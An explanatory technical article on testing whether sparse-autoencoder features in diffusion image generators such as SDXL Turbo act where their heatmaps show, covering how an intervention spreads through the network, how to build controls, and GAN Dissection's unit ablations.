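# Testing whether a feature in an image generator controls the place where it activates

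## How an image generator stores a picture, and what a feature's heatmap shows

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, SDXL and FLUX turn a written prompt into a picture. While running, a generator stores the unfinished picture as a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small area of the image. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, look for features in these vectors. A feature is a direction in the space of possible vectors that matches something a person can recognise, such as a shirt collar, a tiger's stripes or a shadow. It can be strong at some grid positions and absent at others, and researchers can make a heatmap by colouring the finished image according to its strength at each position. A heatmap that is bright on the collar shows that the feature is active there, but not whether the feature causes the generator to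 draw the collar. To test that, researchers add or remove the feature at chosen positions and measure where the picture changes.

### From noise to picture

Most image generators today are diffusion models. In training, engineers add random noise to pictures and fit a network, the denoiser, to predict that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, runs the denoiser, subtracts part of the predicted noise and repeats. Each pass is one denoising step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) used 1,000 steps. SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL trained to use fewer steps, needs one to four.

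Denoising full-size pictures takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, denoised a smaller grid called the latent. A separate network compresses the picture into the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) uses a latent of 128 by 128 positions for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a reduction by a factor of eight in each direction.

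The denoiser in Stable Diffusion and SDXL is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages to a bottleneck, and its second half enlarges it again. Skip connections carry grids from the first half directly to the second. SDXL's U-Net has three levels of resolution, each half as wide and half as tall as the one above. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent is 64 by 64, and the next two levels are 32 by 32 and 16 by 16. The coarsest grid has 256 positions, each corresponding to a square of about 32 by 32 pixels in the output.

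Most of SDXL's transformer layers are at this coarse level, in groups called blocks, which are named for their place in the U-Net. The block down.2.1 is on the way down, mid.0 is in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 are at the start of the way up. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) chose these four from eleven such blocks in SDXL Turbo because switching them off changed the picture most.

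The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder converts the prompt into a series of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. At each grid position the network computes a query from the position's own vector and compares it with a key from each text vector; the better the match, the larger the share of that text vector's value that the position receives. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues the result is

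$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the image grid, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is the length of a query. Different positions can thus draw on different words of the same prompt.

Many diffusion models also use classifier-free guidance. At every step, the denoiser runs once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program pushes the prediction further in the direction from the empty-prompt result to the prompted one. Anyone who adds a feature must therefore decide how to change each pass. Surkov and colleagues found that in SDXL, the effects of adding a feature to both passes counteracted each other, so they add it to the prompted pass and subtract it from the other. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) changes only the prompted pass.

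Newer models have largely replaced the U-Net with a transformer (*Image Generation Models*, 2026). A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes all the tokens through a long stack of similar layers without shrinking the grid. In FLUX Schnell, for example, Surkov and colleagues collected activations from a grid of 64 by 64 tokens, each a vector of 3,072 numbers.

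The experiments on where features act began in 2018 with an older kind of generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces a picture from a random vector, and the discriminator tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generator works in a single pass, without denoising steps. Like a diffusion model, it holds grids of numbers that grow from coarse to fine, and each of its channels, or units, has a value at every grid position. A single unit can therefore serve as a feature, as a learned direction does in a diffusion model.

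### The sparse autoencoder and the activation map

In diffusion models researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the activations of the large one. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $h$, the version that Surkov and colleagues use computes

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{act}})\big)$$

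$$h' = W^{\mathrm{dec}}s + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It gives every feature in the dictionary a score, keeps the $k$ highest, and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative values. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder direction, written $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ for feature number $\rho$. The decoder adds up these columns, weighted by the entries of $s$. The terms $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{act}}$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts the weights and offsets so that the reconstruction $h'$ comes close to $h$ while only a few features are on. For SDXL Turbo, $h$ has 1,280 entries and the dictionary has 5,120 features.

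Studies use different vectors as $h$. Surkov and colleagues use a block's update, which is the vector leaving the block minus the vector entering it, so their features describe what that one block adds at a position. *D-Scope* (2026) uses a diffusion transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A feature there can reflect anything the network has added at that position up to the layer where $h$ is taken.

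The autoencoder processes the grid one position at a time, applying the same encoder and decoder to each position's vector. In each block, one SDXL Turbo picture supplies 256 vectors, and the 1.5 million training prompts supplied 384 million. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) applies autoencoders to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the same way, but trains separate ones for early, middle and late denoising steps.

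The same encoder processes every position, so each feature has one number per position. These numbers form a grid called the feature's activation map. To draw the heatmap, Surkov and colleagues enlarge the 16 by 16 map to the size of the image and lay it on top, with red for the strongest activation and blue for the weakest above zero. In their heatmaps, one feature in up.0.0 is active on the buttons of a suit, another on an animal's lower jaw, and one in mid.0 mostly on the border of the image. Their project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, describes the active regions as scattered in down.2.1 and up.0.1 and more concentrated in mid.0 and up.0.0.

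The size of an active region depends partly on $k$, the maximum number of features the autoencoder keeps active at each position. With $k = 10$, a picture's 256 positions have at most 2,560 active entries in total. The autoencoder has 5,120 features, so the average feature is active at no more than half a position per picture. With $k = 160$, the value in the best autoencoders of Surkov and colleagues, the average is at most eight positions. A zero on the map can also mean only that $k$ other features scored higher at that position, and the feature's direction may still be present in the vector there.

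The encoder determines where a feature is active and how strongly, and a heatmap shows only this. The decoder direction determines what the feature adds to the vector when it is on. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper about language models, treats an autoencoder's features as a set of unlabelled detectors and describes the encoder as discriminative and the decoder as generative. Training links the encoder and decoder because both serve the same reconstruction, but they have separate weights. In the experiments of Surkov and colleagues, these weights start out tied and can then diverge.

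An experimenter can use the decoder direction without the encoder by adding a multiple of $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ to the vectors at any positions, regardless of the activation map. Surkov and colleagues put a tiger-texture feature on a pirate's face this way. The activation map doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the addition.

### How an addition at one position reaches the others

Suppose an experimenter adds the tiger-texture direction only at four neighbouring positions on a cat's back, in one of the 16 by 16 grids. The other 252 vectors in that grid are unchanged at first, but they soon change too.

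Convolution spreads a change at one position to its neighbours, because a convolutional layer computes each new vector from a small window of old ones. If the window is three positions wide, each layer spreads the change by one position in every direction. Four such layers spread it by four positions, or about 128 pixels at this level of the U-Net. If convolution were the only way the change could spread, its reach would have a known limit.

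Self-attention has no such limit. It works like cross-attention, except that the keys and values come from the image grid, so every position receives a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions. If the vector at a position on the cat's back changes, its key and value change too, and one layer is enough to pass the difference to the far corner of the picture. How much arrives depends on the attention weights, which may be close to zero for most pairs of positions. Each transformer block at SDXL's coarsest level contains ten layers, according to Podell and colleagues, and each layer has its own self-attention. Cross-attention does not move information between positions directly, but it can enlarge an existing change, because a position with an altered vector produces an altered query and so receives different information from the prompt.

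A change at some positions can also affect the others through normalisation over the grid, which is easier to overlook. *Group Normalization* (2018) defines a layer that subtracts a mean from the activations and divides the result by a standard deviation, both computed over a group of channels and the full height and width of the grid. Stable Diffusion's U-Net uses an adaptive form of this layer, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes. If the values at four positions change, the mean and standard deviation used at all 256 positions change too.

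For example, if a group of channels has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, raising all its values by 1.5 over a quarter of the grid raises the mean to about 0.38 and the standard deviation to about 1.19. The layer then subtracts 0.38 at every untouched position and shrinks the result by about 16 percent. The same addition at only four positions moves the mean by about 0.02 and the standard deviation by less than 2 percent. A real decoder direction has positive and negative entries, so the mean would usually move less. A large intervention mask, the set of positions that the experimenter changes, can therefore disturb the rest of the picture through this arithmetic alone.

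Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Spooky Action at a Distance*, showed that a network can learn to send information through normalisation. They trained small one-dimensional convolutional networks to output the position of each number in a sequence of 600 random numbers. Without normalisation, a network could do this only within 64 places of either end, which was as far as its convolutions could carry information from the edges. With normalisation, it could do this along the whole sequence. These were toy networks trained on a task that rewards long-range communication, so the result shows that the route exists but not how much information an image generator sends through it. Diffusion transformers mostly avoid this problem because their layer normalisation treats each token separately, but the self-attention in every layer can still carry information between distant places.

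Later blocks then repeat the process. Each block adds its update to the vectors it received, so the tiger direction stays in the running total and is part of the input to every later block. An addition at down.2.1 still has to pass through the bottleneck and the entire upward half of the U-Net, while an addition at up.0.1 passes through less of the network before it reaches the output. For this reason alone, we should expect additions in early blocks to spread further, though the model's learned weights could damp or amplify the change.

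The last route is through later denoising steps. Each step's output is the next step's input, and a small difference in the latent can lead the denoiser to a different picture. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) measured how strongly each output pixel of a denoiser depends on each input pixel, using small photographs from CIFAR-10. At very low noise, an output pixel depended almost entirely on the input at the same place. At higher noise, it depended on a wider area, mostly within a square of 15 by 15 pixels. Noise is highest in the first steps, so an early change can affect a wider area within each step and has more steps in which to grow.

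That locality is not guaranteed. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026), building on earlier work by Lukoianov and colleagues, attributes it mainly to correlations in the training pictures rather than to the network's design, and its analysis allows for dependence that is far from local. SDXL's behaviour is consistent with the general account. When Surkov and colleagues began an intervention at a later step, more of the original image survived. The route from one step to the next does not exist in SDXL Turbo's one-step mode, so the other routes are simpler to study there.

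### Why the map cannot settle where a feature acts

The same mixing happens before the encoder runs. The layers that produce each vector have already combined the whole grid with the prompt, so although the encoder reads one position at a time, an activation on the cat's back can depend on something at the edge of the frame. Results from Surkov and colleagues show that information about the surroundings reaches every position in SDXL Turbo's U-Net. The U-Net receives no explicit signal about where on the grid a vector sits, yet simple linear classifiers could recover the row and column from a single vector with more than 95 percent accuracy in all four blocks.

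A heatmap is good evidence of where a pattern is present in one block's activations at one denoising step, but it doesn't establish what the feature controls. Tinaz and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which predicts the layout of the finished picture from activation maps. Successful prediction establishes a correlation, so they use interventions to look for evidence of cause. A feature that is active on the collar might change only the collar, or it might change the whole scene because later layers pass on what it adds. In SDXL Turbo, the amount of change outside the active area varies considerably between blocks.

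Changing a feature's strength might also change the picture very little. In the case studies of Surkov and colleagues, most features of mid.0 had heatmaps specific enough to interpret, marking, for example, the lower right part of faces, or necks and what people wear on them. Yet strengthening or weakening those features had only subtle effects on the picture. One feature in up.0.0 was active on pavilions, but changing its strength did not have the effect its heatmap suggested.

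## The test: where to intervene, what to measure and what to compare with

To find out where a feature acts, an experimenter generates two pictures from the same prompt and starting noise, and changes the feature at chosen grid positions in the second run only. Any difference between the pictures then comes from that change. The full procedure combines steps from several studies. Three narrow searches of arXiv, for local interventions and for measures of change inside and outside a region, found no standard protocol, though one may exist elsewhere.

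### From two pictures to an effect map

In the first run the experimenter changes nothing and records both the finished picture and the feature's activation map. The second run needs an intervention mask $M$, a grid with 1 at every position to change and 0 elsewhere, and a strength $\alpha$. The program then adds the decoder direction $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ at the masked positions:

$$h'_{ij} = h_{ij} + \alpha M_{ij}\mathbf{f}_\rho$$

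Here $h_{ij}$ is the vector at row $i$ and column $j$. Surkov and colleagues use this formula with masks that a user draws by hand. To ablate the feature instead, the program subtracts what the feature contributed, which is its activation $S_{ij}$ times its decoder direction:

$$h'_{ij} = h_{ij} - M_{ij}S_{ij}\mathbf{f}_\rho$$

Both formulas leave the rest of the vector unchanged. A program could instead encode the vector, change one feature's score and replace the vector with the decoder's output, but this would also introduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid this error by adding only the difference between the reconstructions with and without the change. A study that replaces the whole vector needs a baseline run that encodes and decodes it without changing any feature. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations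 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an image classifier, includes one.

The effect map is the difference between the two pictures at each place. A simple version adds up the absolute differences in red, green and blue at each pixel, which gives a number from 0 to 765. Averaging over squares of 32 by 32 pixels gives a 16 by 16 grid that the experimenter can compare with an SDXL Turbo activation map. As a check, a second run with no intervention should produce an effect map of zeros. If it doesn't, the sampler is probably drawing fresh random noise during generation, and the experimenter has to hold that noise constant too.

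When an image takes several denoising steps, the mask can stay fixed or follow the feature. *D-Scope* uses the same mask at every step in its steering experiments. In its style-removal experiments, it re-encodes the current activations at each step and changes the feature only where it exceeds a threshold. A fixed mask is better for testing whether the feature controls a particular place, because if the mask follows the feature, the intervention at one step can alter which positions are changed at the next.

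The experimenter must also decide how much activation is enough to include a position in the mask. Gu and colleagues use the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80 percent of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. For their measurements, Surkov and colleagues count a patch as inside the active area if its activation is above the image's median, and as outside if its activation is zero. They leave out patches that meet neither condition, so the comparison misses any change there. In *D-Scope*, the mask comes from a segmentation model that outlines an object, such as a dress. That mask is well suited to testing whether a direction can change a chosen object, but testing the heatmap requires a mask made from the heatmap.

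### Four runs

The first intervention is to ablate the feature where it is active, which measures what it contributes to the picture the generator was already making. If removing the collar feature makes a collar disappear, the generator needed that feature to draw the collar. If the collar stays, the feature may still have helped, because other features can carry the same information and later blocks can restore it from the prompt. The aircraft study suppresses a feature once at its most active position and once at all 49 positions of the grid. If only the second intervention has an effect, the remaining positions were probably making up for the missing one. Neither version shows what the feature would do in a place where it was absent.

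The second run adds the feature only where it is already active, which helps to identify the property it controls. Gu and colleagues did this in a vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors, and used a separate decoder to turn the altered vectors back into pictures. One feature was active on birds with pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight. Increasing it made the tail whiter, which supported the interpretation that it represented pale feathers. They also found pairs of features that were active in nearly the same places but changed different things, such as whether a pattern was present and how dense it was.

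They then tested whether pictures made by intervention help predict a feature's activations. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to pick which of two new images activated a feature more. It was given examples with high and low activation and, in a second condition, the intervention pictures as well. The extra pictures improved its accuracy in seven of eight settings, but by at most 1.8 percentage points. This modestly supports the idea that interventions reveal something the heatmap doesn't. The test can't show whether location matters, because the feature, the mask and the relevant object were all in the same place.

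Adding the feature only where it is inactive can show whether its direction acts there or elsewhere in the image. Suppose an experimenter adds a collar feature to a patch of sky. If something like a collar appears in the sky, the direction acts where it is applied. If the sky stays the same and the shirt changes, the direction acts at a distance. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the sky may be the wrong setting for a collar. Surkov and colleagues suspect that features in up.0.0 often need suitable features in earlier and later blocks before they can change the picture. The experimenter should also check the encoder's scores, in case the feature narrowly missed the top $k$ there.

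The fourth run adds the feature at every position. This shows what the direction does when its area isn't limited, but leaves no untouched positions in which to measure spread. The run can still reveal that a feature needs particular content to act on. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a related result for removal. Suppressing a painting feature at every patch of DINOv2, a vision encoder, removed the painting from a predicted map of the image's objects and left the other objects almost unaffected.

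A more extreme version of the fourth run uses an empty prompt. Surkov and colleagues replace a block's entire update with one feature at every position. They set its strength to the feature's average positive activation multiplied by $k$, to compensate for switching off the other features. Features from up.0.1 produce pictures that look like textures, though the unchanged blocks also contribute to these pictures. With the same noise and no intervention, the empty prompt gives something like a green and brown nature painting.

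### Two meanings of "global"

People can call a feature global for two reasons. It might be active at only a few positions but change the whole image. For example, a storm feature might be active only on the clouds but also darken the ground. Or it might change only the positions where it is active, but normally be active at every position in the image, as a film-grain feature might be.

Ablating either feature where it is active changes the whole picture, and so does adding either one everywhere. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to apply the feature to a small part of the grid, such as one corner, and see whether the rest changes. The table shows the expected results in the ideal case, with a local feature for comparison.

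| Intervention | Local feature, active in a small area | Spreading feature, active in a small area | Local feature, active everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate where active | Active area changes | Whole picture changes | Whole picture changes |
| Add where active | Active area changes | Whole picture changes | Whole picture changes |
| Add where inactive | New area changes | Whole picture changes | No inactive positions to use |
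| Add everywhere | Whole picture changes | Whole picture changes | Whole picture changes |
| Add in one corner | Corner changes | Whole picture changes | Corner changes |

The last row is a variant of the second or third run with a smaller mask. A feature that is active everywhere needs this variant because its mask otherwise covers the entire grid, leaving no area outside it. For example, when Surkov and colleagues turn on the features of up.0.1 everywhere, texture fills the whole picture because the mask covers all of it. They report that these features usually act locally and are poorly suited to being turned on everywhere.

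Real features often won't fit any one of these columns exactly. A film-grain feature, for example, could change the corner strongly and everything else slightly, so the experimenter needs to measure the changes as well as look at the images.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a feature is active at 40 of 256 grid positions, and an experimenter adds it at those 40. On the effect map's scale from 0 to 765, the mean change is 60 inside the mask and 12 outside. These numbers and the variations on them below are invented.

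The ratio of the two means is 5, so the change at an average position inside the mask is five times the change at an average position outside. But only 48 percent of the total change is inside the mask, because the small changes at the 216 positions outside add up. The total change is $40 \times 60 = 2{,}400$ inside and $216 \times 12 = 2{,}592$ outside. The ratio alone therefore makes the effect look more local than it is.

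Both numbers are correct. The ratio compares how strongly each position changes, and the share describes where the change as a whole is. If $a$ is the fraction of the grid inside the mask and $r$ is the ratio, then

$$\text{share inside} = \frac{ar}{ar + (1-a)}.$$

With 40 positions in the mask, the ratio must exceed 5.4 for more than half of the change to fall inside it, and with four positions the ratio must exceed 63. With 128 positions, a ratio of 5 already puts 83 percent of the change inside. A study that reports a ratio should therefore also report the size of the mask.

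Now suppose the experimenter repeats the run at the same 40 positions, but adds a vector of the same length in a random direction instead of the feature's direction. The mean change is 30 inside and 10 outside.

| Intervention | Mean inside | Mean outside | Ratio | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 60 | 12 | 5 | 48% |
| Random direction | 30 | 10 | 3 | 36% |
| Difference, as a rough guide | 30 | 2 | 15 | 74% |

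Even the random direction has a ratio of 3, because a disturbance tends to be strongest where the experimenter applies it. A ratio above 1 is therefore weak evidence that a feature controls its own area. After the random run, most of the outside figure of 12 looks like the effect that any addition of the same size would have on the rest of the picture, so the feature looks more local than it did before that run.

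The last row is only a rough guide because subtracting image distances does not give the distance between the altered images. Suppose the random direction makes a pixel 10 units brighter and the feature makes the same pixel 12 units darker. Their distances from the original differ by 2, but the two altered pixels are 22 units apart. The experimenter should report both rows and use many random directions. If the random directions' outside means range from 7 to 14, a value of 12 for the feature is ordinary, but if they all fall between 9 and 11, the feature probably has some spread of its own.

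### Different maps with the same average

An outside mean of 12 can come from very different effect maps. The change might be 12 at every outside position, or about 60 at 43 positions and zero at the other 173, which would suggest that the effect has moved to a second place. Similarly, when Surkov and colleagues tried to delete objects from pictures, a common failure was that the object disappeared from its original place and appeared in another.

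Third, most of the outside change may be right next to the mask. If the 40 active positions form a block of five by eight, away from the image border, they have 30 immediate neighbours. If each neighbour changes by 50, the remaining 186 positions change by about 6 on average. The ratio is still 5 and the share is still 48 percent. An experimenter can distinguish the three cases by publishing the effect map and plotting the mean change against distance from the mask.

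The cause of an activation can be in a different place too. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes "Elsewhere" features in the vision encoder DINO. They are active away from an object, but removing the object from the image turns them off. Gu and colleagues found such a feature among the largest contributors to a feature describing a whole image, and intervening on it where it was active changed the reconstructed picture considerably. If an image generator has similar features, a feature whose heatmap covers the background could depend on the object in front. Only the effect map would show whether adding the feature changes the background, the object or both.

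The choice of distance also affects the result, so ratios from different measures are not comparable. *PandA* (2022), which edits parts of GAN pictures, divides the norm of the change over the whole area outside a region by the norm of the change over the whole region, so a smaller number means a more local edit. If the norm is the usual square root of summed squares and the change is even within each area, the invented feature above scores about 0.46. Region size still affects this score, but through its square root. *Unsupervised Region-Based Image Editing of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2024) compares mean squared error inside and outside a mask. Squaring gives large changes more weight, so the invented ratio of 5 would become 25 for the same two pictures.

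The same study compares its method with another at settings that give the two similar overall error. This precaution is useful because a method that barely changes the picture will also barely change the area outside the mask.

### Strength and the model's normal range

A feature can look local at low strength and global at high strength, so testing only one strength could give either result. In one *D-Scope* example, doubling the strength brought a dress no closer to the target description but nearly doubled the change outside the dress on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Plotting the changes inside and outside the region at several strengths is more informative.

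Strengths also need a common scale. *D-Scope* measures the typical length of the model's vectors at the same block and denoising step in 200 unmodified pictures. A strength of 0.15 adds a vector 15 percent of that length. Surkov and colleagues often scale the addition by the feature's activation at each position instead. This preserves the shape of the activation map, but the same setting adds a longer vector for a more active feature. Two features may therefore produce different outside changes at that setting only because one was more active.

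On the activation-based scale, a setting of −1 removes exactly the contribution that the autoencoder assigned to the feature. Surkov and colleagues describe turning features off, but their pictures use a setting of −6, which subtracts six times the original contribution and leaves −5 times that contribution in the vector. The pictures therefore show the effect of pushing hard in the opposite direction, which may differ from the effect of removing the feature.

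Large changes of either sign can produce activations that the model never produces on its own. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) links such activations to visible damage in the picture. In language models, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of the observed activations, so no weighted sum of them could reproduce it. Observed activations alone cannot determine how a model will respond to such an edit. A wide effect at high strength may therefore show how the generator breaks and give little evidence about the feature's normal role. Ablation at −1 and additions no larger than the feature's usual activation carry less of this risk.

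### Choosing the comparison

A random direction with the same norm controls for the size of the intervention, but it probably lies even further from the model's normal activations than a decoder direction does. The decoder direction of an unrelated feature is a useful second control, since training fitted it to real activations. If the effects of both controls spread as widely as those of the feature under test, the spread is not specific to that feature.

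The searches found no image-generator study that used a random direction of equal norm as a comparison. The closest they found was the aircraft study, which suppresses a randomly chosen feature for comparison. In its style-removal experiments, *D-Scope* compares the matching intervention with a mismatched one, which applies the feature, threshold and scale for one style to pictures in another. A classifier stopped recognising the original style in 53.8 percent of SANA pictures after the matching intervention, against 3.5 percent after the mismatched one. This is good evidence that the choice of feature matters, but the comparison doesn't control for the size of the change. The mismatched feature may rarely exceed its threshold on those pictures, and so may change them very little.

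The test needs a separate control for mask size, because a feature with a small heatmap can look less local than one with a large heatmap even when the two disturb the rest of the picture equally. *PaintBench* (2026) tested image-editing models on pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and divided the number of pixels that changed by the number that were supposed to change. The median ratio was about 1 to 8, depending on the model, for regions of at least 256 by 256 pixels, and about 50 to 1,400 for regions smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. These models weren't editing single features, but the same arithmetic applies. If every edit accidentally disturbs about 60,000 pixels, that is less than the area of a 256-pixel square but almost 60 times the area of a 32-pixel square.

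The position of the mask can also matter. *SAeUron* (2025) found more active features at central positions of Stable Diffusion's grid than in the background, and often many in the corners. A feature added in the centre acts on more detailed content, which may respond differently. To control for both size and position, the experimenter can repeat the run with the same feature and a mask of the same size and shape at different positions on the grid.

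### Edges and blur

A mask's effect on the picture doesn't stop sharply at the mask's edge. Cassano and colleagues can widen their masks by a set number of patches, because information about an object may reach neighbouring positions. *D-Scope* leaves out a margin of 12 pixels around the mask when it measures change outside it. One grid position covers 32 pixels in SANA-Sprint and 16 in Nitro-1-PixArt, two of the models it tests, so some of the change that spreads into a neighbouring position still counts as outside change. Whether it should count depends on the claim being tested. A collar feature that also changes the fabric beside the collar is less precise than its heatmap, but we wouldn't call it global.

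LPIPS adds blur of its own because it compares the internal activations of a vision network, each of which depends on a window of many pixels. A change just inside the mask can therefore raise the score just outside it. To measure this blur, the experimenter can paste the altered inside into the original picture and compute the score again. The outside of this composite is identical to the original, so any nonzero score there is due to blur. Plain colour differences don't have this blur, but they can be large when a striped wall moves by a few pixels, even though a viewer would hardly notice.

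### The prompt, and features that seem to do nothing

A feature's effect also depends on what the prompt calls for. The benchmark in *D-Scope* tests each target in ten contexts, five where the prompt leaves the relevant property open and five where it specifies a competing one. For a rose in full bloom, one prompt mentions only a rose and its counterpart asks for a closed bud. In the second case the added feature has to overcome the text, which the network receives again in later layers. A strong addition might succeed where a weak one might have no visible effect. One picture can't show how broadly a feature works, so the experimenter should repeat each run with several prompts and several noise samples.

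The same caution applies when a feature has no visible effect, as with many features of mid.0 in SDXL Turbo. The strength may be too low, the prompt may counteract the addition, or other features may compensate for an ablation. The intervention may also fail to change the feature as intended. Gu and colleagues found that the patch features they monitored moved in the intended direction in only 64.4 percent of cases, when chance would give about 50 percent. If the picture doesn't change, an experimenter can run the encoder at a later denoising step, or on the finished image, to see whether the feature's activation has changed. If it has, and the picture stays the same across a range of strengths, prompts and noise samples, it is more plausible that the feature has little control over what appears in the picture.

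## GAN Dissection: switching units on and off at chosen places

The test began with GANs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) switched groups of units off and on in a generator and measured which objects disappeared from or appeared in the picture. They presented the work at a conference in 2019 and revised the method in 2020. Later researchers moved to diffusion models, and from single units to SAE features, but the same logic applies.

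The generators were Progressive GANs, each trained on one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. Most of the interventions were made at layer 4 of 15, where the generator has an 8 by 8 grid of positions with 512 units at each. The output image is 256 by 256 pixels, so each position corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square, as at the coarsest level of SDXL Turbo.

### Matching a unit to an object

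Bau and colleagues first looked for units whose activation maps coincide with a class of object. They enlarge a unit's map to the size of the picture and keep the pixels above a threshold. A segmentation network, a separate model that assigns each pixel to a class such as "tree", marks where the object is. The score is the overlap of the two regions divided by the area they cover together, known as intersection over union:

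$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\right|}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged map of unit $u$, $s_c(x)$ marks the pixels of class $c$ in the picture $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages over pictures made from different random vectors $z$. The threshold $t_{u,c}$ maximizes the information that the unit's active area gives about the object's location, relative to the total uncertainty in the two maps. The unit's label is the class with the highest score.

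One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, which varied in colour, material and viewpoint. If the two regions are equal in size, a score of 0.34 means about half of each overlaps the other, so even a good match is loose. Many units can also match the same class, as in the living-room generator, where 65 of the 512 units in layer 4 matched sofas.

Bau and colleagues also compared these labels with labels written by people. Workers described the living-room units after seeing the image patches where each was most active, and they agreed on a word for 201 of the 512. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those, and other workers accepted 149. The five rejected labels resulted from the choice of pictures. For example, one unit looked like a sofa unit in the 20 pictures where it was most active, but across 1,000 pictures it was more often active on ceilings. A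 small set of heatmaps can therefore mislead people about where a unit is active.

### Choosing units by their effect

A good match does not show whether the unit helps to draw the object. The follow-up paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), gives an example from a generator of kitchen images. The peak activation of one window unit predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But some pictures had large windows when the unit was inactive, so other units can probably draw windows too.

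The authors therefore intervened on sets of units. To ablate a set $U$ at positions $P$, they force its values there to zero. To insert it, they force each value to a constant $k$, the unit's average activation at places where the object is present. They then compute the average causal effect of the set on class $c$:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

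The units are inserted in picture $x_i$ and ablated in picture $x_a$, and $s_c$ indicates whether the object is present at $P$. GAN Dissection divides by the object's usual frequency to compare rare objects with common ones.

There are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to try. Instead the authors give every unit a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1, which sets how far the intervention applies to it. With $r_P$ for the vector of all units at the chosen positions, $r_{\bar P}$ for the rest of the grid and $f$ for the remaining layers, the two partly altered pictures are

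$$x'_a = f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\; r_{\bar P}\big), \qquad x'_i = f\big(\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\; r_{\bar P}\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. Gradient descent then searches for

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha\big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert\alpha\rVert_2\big).$$

The second term penalises large weights, so the search tends to select a small set of units. The search starts from weights proportional to the IoU scores. When it ends, GAN Dissection keeps the 20 units with the largest weights.

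The average causal effect combines the results of insertion and ablation. In an invented example, doors are present at 2 percent of the tested positions, insertion raises this to 6 percent, and ablation lowers it to 0.5 percent. The score is the difference between 6 and 0.5 percent divided by the usual 2 percent, which is 2.75. Insertion contributes 2 of this and ablation 0.75. Ablation can never contribute more than 1, because it can't remove more doors than there are, but insertion can contribute far more when the object is rare. A high score could therefore come from units that add doors easily but whose removal leaves most existing doors in place, so it helps that the main experiments report ablation and insertion separately.

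### Removing people, windows and chairs

Bau and colleagues found 20 units for each of five object classes in a generator of conference-room pictures, and ablated each set in 1,000 pictures. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared altogether.

How well removal worked also depended on the type of scene. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes a window shrank or a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced it. "GAN Dissection" hypothesizes that removal is difficult when nearly all the training pictures contain the object, because the generator never learned to draw the scene without it. A simpler explanation is that more than 20 units contribute to such objects, which the 65 sofa units suggest is possible. Ablating larger sets would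 help distinguish the two explanations, though the whole picture may break down if enough units are removed.

In the 2020 paper, ablating the 20 units that best matched trees in a church generator removed 53.3 percent of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been, while the other buildings looked the same. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had computed details of the building that the tree then hid. An effect map would show a large change at the tree's position, but part of that change would be new wall, which the tree units did not produce.

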